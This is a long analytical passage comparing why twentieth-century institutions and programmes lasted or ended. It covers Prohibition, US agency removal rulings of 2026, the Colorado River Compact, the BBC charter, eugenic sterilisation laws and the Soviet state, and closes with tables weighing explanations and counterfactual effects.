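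Entrenching Prohibition in the Constitution also protected it less than it appeared to. The amendment banned "intoxicating liquors" but left Congress to define them, and an ordinary law of 1919 set the limit at 0.5% alcohol. In March 1933 another ordinary law raised the limit for beer to 3.2% by weight, so Americans could legally buy beer eight months before repeal. Enforcement depended on annual budgets and on the states, and New York repealed its enforcement law in 1923.

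### Regulators the president couldn't dismiss

Congress used a weaker kind of entrenchment to protect some officials from the president, who could dismiss them only for a good reason, such as misconduct. A later Congress could repeal this protection by ordinary law.

Congress created the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, in 1913 and restructured it in 1933 and 1935. According to the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), it combines 12 regional banks, which commercial banks own, with a board of seven governors. The governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and Congress doesn't control the Fed's budget. One term ends every two years, so a president who waits for terms to end can fill only two of the seven seats in four years. But governors often leave early, which gives presidents more influence.

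The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which Congress created in 1914 to police unfair competition, has five commissioners with seven-year terms. The law allowed the president to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". President Franklin Roosevelt fired one of them, William Humphrey, in 1933 without giving any of these reasons. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary.

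In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt. Nine years earlier it had held that a president could fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent, because the Constitution gives the president the executive power. It now said the FTC's work was mostly "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", so its commissioners didn't have to answer to the president. Congress later protected the heads of dozens of agencies in much the same way.

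### The rulings of June 2026

In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He said that keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of misconduct. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissals by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled the 1935 decision. The majority held that the FTC uses executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies on behalf of the United States, and that the president must be able to remove at will anyone who uses such power.

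Slaughter argued that Congress had relied on the old precedent for decades when it designed agencies. The majority replied that this reliance was the problem. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), both the dissent and Justice Gorsuch, who was in the majority, suggested that Congress might never have given these agencies so much power without the protection from removal. Congress could take the power back, but Gorsuch noted that it would probably need a two-thirds majority to override a veto. The ruling has therefore in effect entrenched the president's control over the agencies.

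On the same day, the Court ruled the other way on the Federal Reserve. Trump had tried to fire Lisa Cook, one of its governors, in August 2025 over an allegation, which she denies, that she committed mortgage fraud before joining the board. The Court voted five to four to leave her in office while her case continues. It held that the governors' protection from removal is constitutional, that the president needs a substantial reason to remove one, and that a governor must first be told the charges and given a chance to respond.

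The majority justified the exception by history, since the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816, were also largely free of presidential control. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) reports that Justice Barrett, who dissented, saw a "serious tension" with the FTC ruling. Brookings' *Fed independence after Trump v. Cook* finds the historical evidence weak and concludes that the majority made a policy judgement that presidential control of interest rates would be too harmful.

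If Brookings is right, the central bank kept its protection mainly because losing it would have alarmed people far outside the bank. Investors who expect a president to force interest rates down also expect inflation, so they immediately demand higher interest on loans to the government. Few people would lose money the day after a president took control of the FTC. The two laws were similar in wording and age, so neither wording nor age explains the different outcomes. But a single vote decided the second case, so it is weak evidence.

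As of late 2026, the president can probably fire members of dozens of other commissions at will, including those of the labour relations board and the energy regulator. Congress can still slow these commissions down. For example, it could require a supermajority of commissioners for any decision, which would give minority-party members a veto, although the president may now be able to fire them for using it.

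PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026) reports that on 9 October Trump set up a committee to examine the allegations against Cook, with a hearing planned for early November. It consists of his chief economic adviser and two other people he chose for government posts. ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reports that the hearing was postponed to December, and that on 17 November Cook's lawyer said she would not attend because the committee seemed to hide a decision already made. Brookings expects the five justices to keep supporting the Federal Reserve's independence. But the justices haven't decided whether the allegations would be sufficient cause, or whether Cook could stay in office during another lawsuit if the White House first gives her a hearing.

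### A river divided in wet years

The Colorado River Compact is harder to change than a constitutional amendment. Seven American states signed it in November 1922, and any change requires the consent of Congress and all seven states, so a single state can block one.

The states had good reasons to want a permanent agreement. Under western water law, whoever uses water first generally has the better right to it, and in June 1922 the Supreme Court applied this rule to a dispute between two states. California was growing fast, and Colorado, Utah, Wyoming and New Mexico, which form most of the Upper Basin, feared that it would claim the river before they could use it. California wanted a large federal dam and needed the other states' support in Congress.

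The compact gave the Upper Basin and the Lower Basin 7.5 million acre-feet a year each, in perpetuity. (An acre-foot, about 1,233 cubic metres, covers an acre to a depth of one foot.) The negotiators relied on estimates that put the river's annual flow above 16 million acre-feet, which seemed to leave a surplus. But those estimates were based on measurements from unusually wet years. By modern estimates, the natural flow at Lee Ferry, the dividing point between the basins, averaged about 18 million acre-feet a year from 1906 to 1922. Tree rings, which are wider in wet years, suggest a long-run average of only 14 to 15 million.

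Eric Kuhn and John Fleck argue in *Science Be Dammed* that the negotiators disregarded lower estimates of the river's flow, including some by the government hydrologist Eugene LaRue, because those estimates were inconvenient for people who wanted to sign a deal and build dams. They also allotted no water to Mexico, which the United States promised 1.5 million acre-feet a year in a 1944 treaty, or to the basin's Native American tribes, whose rights the negotiators set aside in one sentence.

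### Working out the shortfall

Governments have promised 7.5 million acre-feet of water a year to each of the Colorado River's two basins and 1.5 million to Mexico, a total of 16.5 million. Since 2000 the natural flow at Lee Ferry has averaged roughly 12.4 million. The shortfall is about 4.1 million acre-feet a year, or a quarter of the total.

Who bears the loss depends on the compact's wording. The Upper Basin states agreed not to cause the flow at Lee Ferry to fall below 75 million acre-feet in any ten years, an average of 7.5 million a year. The Lower Basin states say that the Upper Basin also owes half of Mexico's share, another 0.75 million a year. The table compares this reading with a rule that would have given each party a fixed percentage. The table ignores evaporation and the smaller rivers that join below Lee Ferry.

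| Millions of acre-feet a year | Promised | Lower Basin's reading | Fixed percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper Basin | 7.5 | 4.15 | 5.64 |
| Lower Basin | 7.5 | 6.75 | 5.64 |
| Mexico | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.13 |
| **Total** | **16.5** | **12.4** | **12.4** |

Under the Lower Basin's reading of the compact, the Upper Basin loses 45% of its promised water and the Lower Basin loses 10%. If the compact had divided the water by fixed percentages, everyone would lose 25%. The Upper Basin states answer that they promised only not to *cause* a shortage, and that the climate has caused this one. They also dispute that they owe half of Mexico's share.

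For decades nobody had to settle the argument. The Upper Basin used much less than its share, and the two main reservoirs, Lake Mead and Lake Powell, were nearly full in 2000. After the reservoirs began to empty, the states and the federal government adopted temporary rules for sharing shortages in 2007 and tightened them in 2019. These rules let the states adapt without reopening the compact, but they were due to expire in 2026.

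### What replaced the expiring rules

The Colorado River states couldn't agree on new rules in time. In June, during the river's worst water year on record, talks were deadlocked and the federal government warned that it would impose a ten-year plan (Myskow 2026, *Feds Will Soon Impose New Framework on Colorado River*). The states still disagreed in late July (Snider 2026, *The West's moment of reckoning is here on the Colorado River*). On 21 August the Interior Department (2026) issued operating rules for 2027 and 2028, within a ten-year framework that also covers later rules. The multi-state agreements ended on 1 October (Winslow 2026, *The states' agreements for the Colorado River have expired. What happens next?*).

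Arizona will lose 760,000 acre-feet a year under the federal plan, 48% more than before, according to ABC15's *Arizona's Colorado River water cuts to increase by 48%* (2026). That is about 27% of the 2.8 million acre-feet the state is entitled to take from the river.

The Colorado River Research Group's *Colorado River Insights, 2026* (2026) says that the system for adapting to change has collapsed and that judges are taking over from negotiators. It also warns that the compact's "tripwires" are starting to be tripped. The best known is a ten-year flow of 82.5 million acre-feet at Lee Ferry, the compact's original 75 million plus half of Mexico's share over ten years. If the flow drops below that level, the Lower Basin can argue that the Upper Basin has broken the compact.

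The compact's permanence gave the Upper Basin what it most wanted in 1922, protection from losing the whole river to California. Percentages would have kept that protection while letting the quantities vary with the flow. The Upper Basin states used percentages in 1948 to divide their own share, because they didn't know how much water would be left for them. The 1922 negotiators entrenched fixed quantities along with the protection, and a state that benefits from those quantities has little reason to give them up.

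### The BBC's expiring charter

Britain, by contrast, set up its national broadcaster under rules that expire. The BBC became a public corporation on 1 January 1927 under a royal charter, which the monarch grants on the government's advice. The first charter lasted ten years. The ninth and current one expires on 31 December 2027, so the average charter will have lasted about 11 years.

Unlike the Colorado compact, which continues if nobody acts, the BBC's charter expires unless it is renewed. Ministers must therefore decide at each expiry what they want from the broadcaster, and they have often changed how it works. The 2007 charter replaced its governors with a trust, and the 2017 charter replaced the trust with a single board and gave regulation to Ofcom, the communications regulator. The BBC's purpose has changed much less. The current charter still requires it to "inform, educate and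 entertain", a phrase associated with John Reith, who ran it in the 1920s.

The deadline also gives the government power over a broadcaster that is supposed to report on it independently. In 2015, shortly before talks on the current charter, ministers persuaded the BBC to pay for free television licences for people over 75, which then cost roughly £750 million a year. The BBC later restricted the free licences to poorer pensioners.

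Requiring renewal can end a useful institution. Congress let the First Bank's charter expire in 1811, and missed the bank during the financial trouble that followed the War of 1812. President Jackson vetoed a renewal for the Second Bank in 1832, and the country then had no central bank for about 80 years. The Federal Reserve's regional banks also began with 20-year charters, but Congress made them permanent in 1927. Otherwise the charters would have come up for renewal in the early 1930s, when thousands of American banks were failing and many people blamed the Federal Reserve.

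The British government opened its current review of the BBC's charter in December 2025 with a consultation that ran until March 2026. The hardest question is how to pay for the BBC, since fewer households buy the television licence that provides most of its income. The options include reforming the licence fee and raising more money from advertising or subscriptions. Some of the BBC's defenders want a permanent charter, with regular reviews of its funding and duties, so that its existence is no longer up for negotiation. If ministers run out of time, they can extend the present charter, as an earlier government did in 1962.

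## Harmful programmes that lasted, in eugenics and in the Soviet state

The negotiators of the Colorado River Compact relied on mistaken figures that still affect seven states. Two other efforts of the period lasted for most of the century and did far more harm. From 1907, governments sterilised people they considered unfit, to make later generations healthier. From 1917, the Bolsheviks in Russia built a one-party state that was supposed to lead to a classless society. Many supporters of both efforts believed they were helping people not yet born.

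### A law for better heredity

The English scientist Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for efforts to improve a population by influencing who has children. He favoured voluntary methods, but in March 1907 Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law, which applied to certain people in state custody, including criminals and people it called "imbeciles". Macmillan's *Indiana Sterilization Law (1907)* reprints the preamble, which claims that heredity "plays a most important part in the transmission of crime, idiocy, and imbecility".

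Indiana halted eugenic sterilisation but later made it legal again. According to the Indiana Historical Bureau's *1907 Indiana Eugenics Law* (2007), a new governor stopped the operations in 1909, and the state's supreme court struck down the law in 1921 because it denied people due process. The court objected only to the procedure, and in 1927 the legislature passed a new sterilisation law with a right of appeal.

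The eugenics movement's main American research centre, the Eugenics Record Office, opened in New York State in October 1910. Mary Harriman, a railway magnate's widow, gave more than $500,000 over eight years, and John D. Rockefeller also contributed (The New York Times' *Harriman philanthropy to have a board of scientific directors* and a note published with it). Harriman then gave the office, with an endowment, to the Carnegie Institution of Washington. Its staff collected family records and trained fieldworkers. By its own accounts, the office's net cost was roughly $1,000 a month over 29 years (the DNA Learning Center's *Notes on the history of the Eugenics Record Office (6)*). Its superintendent, Harry Laughlin, wrote a model sterilisation law, which Virginia drew on in 1924.

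Virginia tested its law on Carrie Buck, a young woman in a state institution. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court voted eight to one to uphold the order to sterilise her. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that it was "better for all the world" to stop the "manifestly unfit" from having children (reproduced in the DNA Learning Center's *Buck vs. Bell Supreme Court Decision (3)*). The legal historian Paul Lombardo later found that Buck had been an ordinary pupil at school. Buck said she became pregnant after a relative of her foster parents raped her. Her lawyer had close ties to the institution and barely defended her.

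### How far it spread

*Victims of eugenic sterilisation in Utah* (Tabery, Novak and colleagues, 2023) reports that 32 American states sterilised over 60,000 people. Alberta in Canada passed a sterilisation law in 1928, Denmark in 1929, and Norway, Sweden and Finland in 1934–35. Hitler's government passed its law in July 1933, and *Ernst Rüdin and the State of Science* (Yudell, 2015) estimates that it sterilised 350,000 to 400,000 Germans.

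The table's California figure comes from Teaching American History's *Buck v. Bell*, and its North Carolina figure from the Los Angeles Times' *Forced sterilization worth $50,000, North Carolina panel says* (2012). The Finland and Japan figures come from Truthdig's *A Short History of Eugenics*, an opinion piece by the philosopher Émile Torres.

| Place | Programme or law | People sterilised |
|---|---|---|
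| Indiana | 1907–1974, with a gap in the 1910s and 1920s | About 2,500 |
| California | 1909–1979 | About 20,000 |
| Utah | 1925–1974 | At least 830 |
| Alberta | 1928–1972 | About 2,800 |
| North Carolina | 1929–1974 | More than 7,500 |
| Denmark | 1929–1967 | About 11,000 |
| Germany | 1934–1945 | 350,000–400,000 |
| Sweden | 1935–1975 | Almost 63,000, about half voluntarily |
| Finland | 1935–1970 | More than 55,000 from 1951, including voluntary cases |
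| Japan | 1948–1996 | More than 16,500 by compulsion |

The Nordic totals are not directly comparable with the others because they include people who wanted the operation. The Swedish government's *Redogörelse för steriliseringsfrågan i Sverige åren 1935–1975 och regeringens åtgärder* (2001), a report to parliament on an official inquiry, reports that about 6,000 people had no say. Another 15,000 applied or consented under something close to coercion, for example because they could not otherwise leave an institution or have an abortion. A further 6,000 cases showed signs of persuasion or pressure. Women made up 93% of the total.

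### What sterilisation could have achieved

Even if the eugenicists had diagnosed everyone correctly, sterilisation would have been a very slow way to remove many inherited conditions. Suppose a condition affects 1 person in 10,000 and appears only in people who inherit a harmful version of a gene from both parents. That version then makes up 1% of all copies of the gene, and about 99% of the harmful copies are in healthy carriers, who would not have been sterilised.

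If *q*₀ is the harmful share at the start, and the state sterilises every affected person before they have children, the share after *n* generations is

*q*ₙ = *q*₀ / (1 + *n* × *q*₀)

The number of people with the condition depends on *q*², and halving that number takes about 41 generations, or roughly 1,000 years. The British geneticist R. C. Punnett, who was sympathetic to eugenics, published a calculation of this kind in 1917, ten years before *Buck v. Bell*. A condition that needs only one harmful copy would decline much faster. But poverty, crime and most of what doctors called "feeble-mindedness" don't follow either pattern.

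### Why the operations continued

The Carnegie Institution closed the Eugenics Record Office at the end of 1939, a few years after outside reviewers had judged its records useless for studying genetics. The closure made little difference to the hospitals, because they didn't need the office's research to sterilise people.

Some American sterilisation programmes did not decline rapidly after the world learned what the Nazis had done, although *Eugenics and Involuntary Sterilization* (2015) describes a rapid decline. One researcher counted 2,424 operations in Indiana up to 1963, of which 1,193 took place after 1943. North Carolina carried out almost 80% of its sterilisations after 1945, according to *North Carolina Eugenics Task Force Recommends $50,000 Reparations for Survivors* (2012). The Swedish inquiry also found no clear break in 1945, though coercion became less common during the 1950s.

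By then the work was routine. North Carolina's Eugenics Board approved more than 90% of the petitions it received. In Sweden, some doctors routinely applied to sterilise their patients while others hardly ever did, so staff could refuse to take part, but few objected in principle.

The people most at risk were badly placed to object, since many were poor, young or living in institutions. In Utah, among cases where the age is known, the most common age at sterilisation was 15 to 19. Sweden's parliamentary ombudsman took up the patients' case in 1947 and reported that making sterilisation a condition of discharge broke the law's requirement of consent. Parliament and the government did not visibly respond, and motions in 1955 and 1960, the second from the future prime minister Olof Palme, also came to nothing. Sterilisations in institutions fell sharply in the early 1950s, possibly because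 of the ombudsman's criticism, but the law stayed the same until 1976.

American opponents also faced a Supreme Court precedent, *Buck v. Bell*, from which legislatures could learn what kind of law would survive a challenge. *Centering disability visibility in reproductive health care* notes that the Court has never overturned the decision.

Sterilisation also looked like a way to save money. The judgment in the DNA Learning Center's *Buck vs. Bell Supreme Court Decision (1)* repeats Virginia's argument that inmates who could no longer have children might leave and support themselves. At least 144 women in California's prisons had their tubes tied without proper consent between 2005 and 2012, after the sterilisation laws had ended. *Controlling Reproduction and Disrupting Family Formation* quotes a prison doctor who used similar reasoning, calling the $147,460 bill minimal "compared to what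 you save in welfare".

When genetics stopped supporting sterilisation, Utah's legislators changed the justification for it. The original law allowed sterilisation only if a person would probably pass on a hereditary defect. In 1961 legislators changed the law so that being unlikely to be a fit parent was enough, and Utah continued sterilising people until 1974.

### What ended it, and who was paid

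Most of the remaining laws fell in the 1970s, when patients, disabled people and women were winning stronger legal rights. In 1973 the sterilisation of two Black sisters from Alabama, aged 12 and 14, by a federally funded clinic caused a national scandal. A federal court then restricted federal funding for such operations. Indiana repealed its laws in February 1974. Sweden hardly discussed past abuses when it replaced its law, and since 1976 has allowed sterilisation only at a person's own request.

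Sweden confronted this history two decades later, after the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* published a series of articles in August 1997. Parliament agreed in 1999 to pay 175,000 kronor to each person sterilised against their will. The government expected 500 to 1,000 successful claims, but according to the Living History Forum, a Swedish public agency, just under 2,000 people received the money. That was still only about a tenth as many as the 21,000 who had no say or faced near-coercion, because many had died and the law didn't compensate their heirs.

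In the United States, North Carolina approved a $10 million fund in 2013, or about $45,000 for each of some 220 people. In 2021 California set aside $4.5 million for payments, according to the state's compensation board (CalVCB 2024). Successful applicants were to receive $15,000 and later another $20,000. But KQED's *Forced Sterilization Survivors of California Prisons Face Reparations Deadline* reported that only three survivors of sterilisations from 1909–1979 had been approved. Utah had not even apologised by 2023, when Tabery and colleagues estimated that about 54 of its victims were still alive.

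Japan, which waited longest, made the largest payments. Its Supreme Court ruled in July 2024 that the sterilisation law had been unconstitutional, and parliament then approved 15 million yen (roughly $100,000) for each survivor.

### A state that was meant to disappear

The Bolsheviks had a much larger plan. Lenin argued in *The State and Revolution*, written in 1917, that workers would need a state for a time to suppress their former rulers, and that the state would then wither away. The Russian constitution of July 1918 also set the goal of a socialist society without classes or state power.

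Lenin's government set up a secret police within weeks of taking power and had suppressed every rival party by the early 1920s. In March 1921 the Communist Party banned organised factions among its own members. Party committees controlled appointments to important posts in ministries, factories, newspapers and the army. Like the trustees of Carnegie's peace endowment, party leaders chose their own successors, but they also had an army and could imprison their critics.

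Soviet records list about 682,000 executions in 1937–38 alone, and at least 1.6 million deaths in labour camps and colonies between 1930 and 1953. The famine of 1931–33, which followed the seizure of peasants' land and grain, killed more people. R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft estimate 5.5 to 6.5 million deaths, and other estimates exceed 8 million.

Historians' death totals differ partly because they count different things. Timothy Snyder estimates that Stalin's government deliberately killed about 6 million civilians, or 9 million if foreseeable deaths from deportation, hunger and the camps are included. Robert Conquest thought that terror over the whole Soviet period could hardly have killed fewer than 15 million. Some estimates made before the Soviet archives opened were far higher.

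The state also moved steadily away from its stated aim. In 1930 Stalin told a party congress that the state had to become as strong as possible before it could wither away. In its 1961 programme, the party promised to have largely built communism by 1980. By then the state employed most adults, and senior officials used shops and clinics that were closed to everyone else. The government did spread literacy and basic health care, and its industry helped to defeat Germany, but it had promised much more.

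### Why it ended in 1991

Soviet economic growth had been slowing since the 1970s, and the fall in oil prices in 1986 made things worse. These problems gave Mikhail Gorbachev, who became party leader in March 1985, good reasons for reform. But they don't explain why the state collapsed, since North Korea survived a far worse economic crisis in the 1990s.

Gorbachev wanted to save socialism. He relaxed censorship, and in March 1989 he let voters choose between candidates in many districts, where dozens of senior officials lost. A year later the Soviet parliament removed the party's guaranteed leading role from the constitution. The party was well defended against outsiders and dissidents, but it had little protection against its own leader because its members were used to obeying him.

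Every Soviet constitution since 1924 had said that the republics could leave the union, but that right meant nothing in practice until the reforms let them elect their own parliaments. Hardliners attempted a coup in August 1991, but it failed within three days when troops didn't storm the Russian parliament. On 1 December more than 90% of Ukrainian voters chose independence, and by the end of the month the Soviet Union no longer existed.

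### How each system missed its mistakes

Stalin's government punished people for reporting bad news. Its census of January 1937 found about 162 million people, millions fewer than Stalin had led the country to expect, partly because of the famine. The government suppressed the results and had several leading statisticians shot. From 1948 to the mid-1960s it also stopped most research in genetics, because the agronomist Trofim Lysenko had persuaded the leadership that the field was bourgeois nonsense. The system could correct some errors, but only after Stalin died in 1953, when his successors released most political prisoners.

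The United States and Sweden had elections, independent courts and a free press throughout their sterilisation programmes. These institutions did little to protect people whom the authorities had locked up or declared incompetent, and whom most voters never met.

In 1931 the House of Commons rejected a sterilisation bill by 167 votes to 89, although British scientists had founded the eugenics movement. Many Labour members saw the bill as an attack on the working class, whose votes they needed, and the Catholic Church also opposed sterilisation. India began a coercive campaign in the mid-1970s to slow population growth, and the essay *Galton, Ehrlich, Buck* says that about eight million people were sterilised in two years, more than a hundred times the American total. But these people and their families could vote, and in March 1977 they helped to remove Indira Gandhi's government, which ended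 the worst of the campaign.

### Altruism gone wrong, or something else?

In *The Hinge of History*, the philosopher Peter Singer warns that a vast future can make present suffering look trivial. He argues that Marx's vision of communism as the goal of history gave Lenin and Stalin a justification for their crimes. Torres calls longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, a return of eugenics. *Noticing the skulls, longtermism edition* accepts that concern for humanity's future has racist and eugenic precedents, but finds merit in only some of the attacks on longtermism.

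People at the time could not tell bad theories from sound and compassionate ones, which weakens the reply that communism and Nazism were bad theories whose crimes don't count against a good one. *Expertise and the “new science” of eugenics* describes how medical journals between 1907 and 1927 came to present eugenics as a moral duty. One speaker in *Galton, Ehrlich, Buck* instead blames coercion, and sees nothing wrong with voluntary efforts to have healthier descendants. Coercion did cause most of the harm, but coercion is easier to excuse when the aim covers all future generations.

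Concern for the future may also have been partly a cover for saving money or holding on to power. Motives probably varied between people and changed over time. Lenin had spent years in exile for his beliefs before he had any power to protect, while many officials of the 1970s had joined the party for a career. Utah's legislators removed heredity from the test for sterilisation in 1961, but the operations continued for another 13 years, so concern for later generations may have started that programme but can't have kept it going.

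## What separates the efforts that lasted from those that did not

Several governments kept sterilisation laws for decades and the Soviet state lasted 74 years, so the fact that an effort lasted does not show that it was good. The table scores fifteen efforts on formal survival, functional survival, loyalty and effect.

| Effort | Formal survival | Functional survival | Loyalty to stated aim | Effect |
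|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOS (1906) | Yes, in a minor role | Yes, by satellite and digital calls | Yes | Probably saved lives |
| Calendar reform (1923) | Never adopted | No | – | None |
| International Labour Organization (1919) | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Unclear |
| League of Nations Council (1920) | No | Yes, by the UN Security Council | Partly | Little on great powers |
| Ban on gas (1925) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some, alongside deterrence |
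| Naval limits (1922) | No | No | Until 1936 | Saved money for a decade |
| Women's suffrage amendment (1920) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Large |
| Prohibition (1920) | No | No | Until 1933 | Less drinking, more smuggling |
| Carnegie Endowment (1910) | Yes | Yes | Mild drift | Unclear |
| Rosenwald Fund (1917) | Closed by design | Schools outlived it | Yes | Large and measured |
| Bank for International Settlements (1930) | Yes | Yes, except reparations | Partly | Unclear |
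| Kellogg–Briand Pact (1928) | Yes | Yes, through the UN Charter | Partly | Disputed |
| Colorado River Compact (1922) | Yes | Yes, under strain | Yes | Large, good and bad |
| Sterilisation laws (from 1907) | No | No | Drifted | Large and harmful |
| Soviet state (1917) | No | No | No | Large, much of it harmful |

Whether an effort still formally exists is a poor guide to how much effect it had. The Rosenwald Fund closed in 1948, but its benefits are the best documented on the list. The Carnegie Endowment and the Bank for International Settlements are still open, and nobody has measured how different the world would be without them. Eight of the fifteen efforts still exist, counting SOS, but this shouldn't be read as a survival rate, because the list deliberately mixes successes and failures.

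Major international organisations often pass on assets or parts of their legal and institutional set-up when they close. Dijkstra et al. found that 21 of the 26 they examined had done so. The International Institute of Agriculture, for example, influenced the design of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization.

### Six explanations, tested on five pairs

Ten of the fifteen efforts form five pairs that were alike in some important way but ended differently. The two constitutional amendments are the closest match, since the states ratified them 19 months apart and they were equally hard to repeal. The same peace treaty created the International Labour Organization (ILO) and the League's Council. SOS and the new calendar both required many governments to adopt one convention, and the gas ban and the naval limits both depended on restraint by rival powers. The Carnegie Endowment and the Rosenwald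 Fund were American foundations with rich founders and broad terms.

In the next table, "for" means a factor was stronger in the effort that lasted, and "against" means it was stronger in the one that didn't. A dash means there was no clear difference or the factor doesn't apply.

| Explanation | SOS / calendar | ILO / Council | Gas ban / naval limits | Suffrage / Prohibition | Carnegie / Rosenwald |
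|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' own interest | For | For | For | For | – |
| Broad membership | Against | – | For | – | – |
| Independent income | Against | – | – | – | For |
| Trustees' or officials' discretion | – | For | – | Against | – |
| Organised constituency | Against | For | – | For | Against |
| Timely renewal | – | For | Against | – | – |

The idea that efforts last when they serve their users' own interests fits all four pairs that test it. A crew in distress wants to send the signal that others recognise. ILO members gave up little by staying, since nobody could make them ratify a convention, whereas enforcing the Council's sanctions meant losing trade. An army that used gas on an equally armed enemy could expect gas in return. Women wanted to keep the vote, whereas many people living under Prohibition wanted to drink.

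But once the outcome is known, it is easy to find an interest that explains it. If Prohibition had lasted, historians could have credited its survival to the families whose wages no longer went to the saloon. Senator Sheppard was looking at the same voters when he judged repeal practically impossible.

Broad membership is a weaker explanation for why some efforts lasted. The gas ban, which was open to every state, outlasted the naval treaty, which had five parties. But SOS lasted after just 27 countries agreed on it, and the much larger League couldn't change the calendar. Germany, Italy and Japan left both the League and the ILO, so their departures can't explain why only the ILO survived. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that one departure may not affect how long an organization lasts, that several make it more likely to end, and that the exit of a regional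 power can even prompt useful reform.

Independent income explains why the foundations lasted almost by definition, since a fund that keeps its capital will usually outlast one that spends it. Most of Carnegie's other foundations also survived, as did a bank that needed no government dues, which supports this explanation. But money can't make people use something. Eastman and Achelis paid for years of campaigning for a new calendar that was never adopted, while SOS came into wide use without a patron.

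Discretion helped the ILO, whose director moved it to Montreal without the agreement of the workers' group chairman. The League Council could rarely act without unanimity. Debre and Dijkstra found that bodies with majority voting were more likely to end in their first years than those that decided by consensus, but less likely to after roughly a decade. Discretion weakened Prohibition, because Congress could define what counted as intoxicating and legalised beer before repeal. Loose terms kept the Carnegie Endowment adaptable, but they also let the Rosenwald trustees close their fund early.

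An organised constituency protected women's suffrage and the ILO, but the Carnegie Endowment has lasted without one, so it can't be essential. Nor was it enough to preserve the Rosenwald Fund. Black communities across the South had raised money for the Fund's schools, and their support helped keep the schools open after the Fund closed. Calendar reform also failed, although its supporters were better organised than those of the SOS distress signal, but its opponents were better organised still.

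Renewal lets the parties repair an agreement they still want, but it also makes it easier for a party that no longer wants the agreement to leave. Timely renewal helped the ILO, which rewrote its aims in 1944, before governments had settled the postwar order. The naval powers also had regular chances to renegotiate, but by the mid-1930s Japan no longer wanted a deal.

### Why these comparisons could mislead

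Chance alone could produce a result as good as the one for users' own interest. Suppose none of the six explanations is true, and each has an even chance of fitting any one of the four pairs. An explanation then has a 1/16 chance of fitting all four. If the explanations are independent, the probability that at least one of the six does so is 1 − (15/16)^6, or about 32%. The real probability is higher, because the cases are well known and their outcomes were already known when the pairs were scored.

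Larger samples reduce the role of luck, but it is still hard to tell cause from effect. In the First World War and its aftermath, four of the 24 intergovernmental organisations open to all states ended, compared with 12 of the 23 that restricted membership. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni notes that most open bodies were also global, so the effect of openness is hard to separate from that of global scope. Size is also partly a result of survival, as the bodies that came through that war and still existed in 2015 had grown from an average of 18 members in 1914 to 125.

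Staff size has a similar problem. Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge that organisations may be strong because major powers invest in them. If so, a large secretariat is partly a sign that powerful members already wanted the organisation to survive.

Between 1944 and 1948, the governments that won the Second World War replaced the League's Council, kept the ILO, let the Bank for International Settlements survive and wrote a ban on force into the UN Charter. Because the same governments made these decisions within a few years, the outcomes are closer to one test of what makes an effort last than to four. If the Axis had won, the ILO, which had moved to Canada and depended on Allied money, would probably have closed whatever its voting rules. Winning the war didn't determine every outcome, though. Britain adopted A4, a German paper standard, 14 years after defeating Germany.

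### Would it have happened anyway?

An effort can last for a century and still make little difference if something similar would have appeared without it. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* explains that the philosopher William MacAskill assesses an action's influence on the future by its significance (how large the effect is), its persistence (how long it lasts) and its contingency (how far it depends on the action). The four tests of survival mostly measure persistence. Judging contingency requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if the founders had done nothing.

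Ships would probably have gained a common distress signal even if the delegates in Berlin had failed to agree on SOS in 1906. Ships were rapidly acquiring radios, and Marconi's operators and the Germans each already had a distress call. After the *Titanic* sank in 1912, governments revised the radio rules that summer and agreed a convention on safety at sea in January 1914. One of these meetings would very likely have settled on a signal. The Berlin decision therefore probably brought a common signal forward by six to eight years, which could have saved many lives but is much less than the 90 years for which SOS was in general use. The choice of letters could more easily have been different, but it hardly mattered. The delegates' more important achievement may have been the duty to exchange messages with rival companies' equipment, because Marconi's company had a commercial reason to resist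 it.

The Geneva Protocol's effect is harder to judge. Ratification doesn't predict which countries refrained from using gas, since Italy used it after ratifying the protocol, while the United States used none even though it had not ratified. Governments had also tried to ban gas twice before, so they would probably have tried again if the Geneva conference had failed.

Other parts of the Protocol seem to have depended more on chance. It covered bacteriological weapons because one Polish general proposed adding them. The UN later used the Protocol as the legal basis for investigating chemical attacks. It may have influenced later law on these weapons more than the conduct of European armies in the Second World War.

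For ordinary laws, somebody has measured the counterfactual. Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023) presents a study by the economist Zach Freitas-Groff of more than 800 state policies that American voters narrowly passed or rejected since 1900. A proposal that wins 50.1% of the vote is much like one that wins 49.9%, so the narrow losers show roughly what would have happened to the narrow winners if they had lost. A hundred years later, just under 80% of the winners were in force. So were just under 40% of the losers, because many of them had passed at a later attempt. The effect of winning is the difference:

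effect = P(in force if passed) − P(in force if rejected) ≈ 80% − 40% = 40 percentage points

About half of the apparent persistence would therefore have happened anyway. For proposals with more than 55% support, Freitas-Groff estimates that the effect after a century is roughly 30 points, about a quarter smaller, because popular ideas tend to get another chance. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) found such second attempts in land conservation, where places that narrowly rejected a referendum later held about 0.5 more referendums on average.

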